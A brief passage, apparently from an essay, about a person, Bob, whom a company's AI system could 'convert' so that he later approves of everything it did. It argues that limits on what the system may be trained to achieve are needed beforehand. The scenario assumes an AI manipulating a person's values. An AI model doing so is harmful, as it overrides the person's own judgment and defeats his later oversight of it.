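None of this would help Bob once he had been converted, because he would approve of the whole record. He needed protection before then, through limits on what the company could train its system to achieve.
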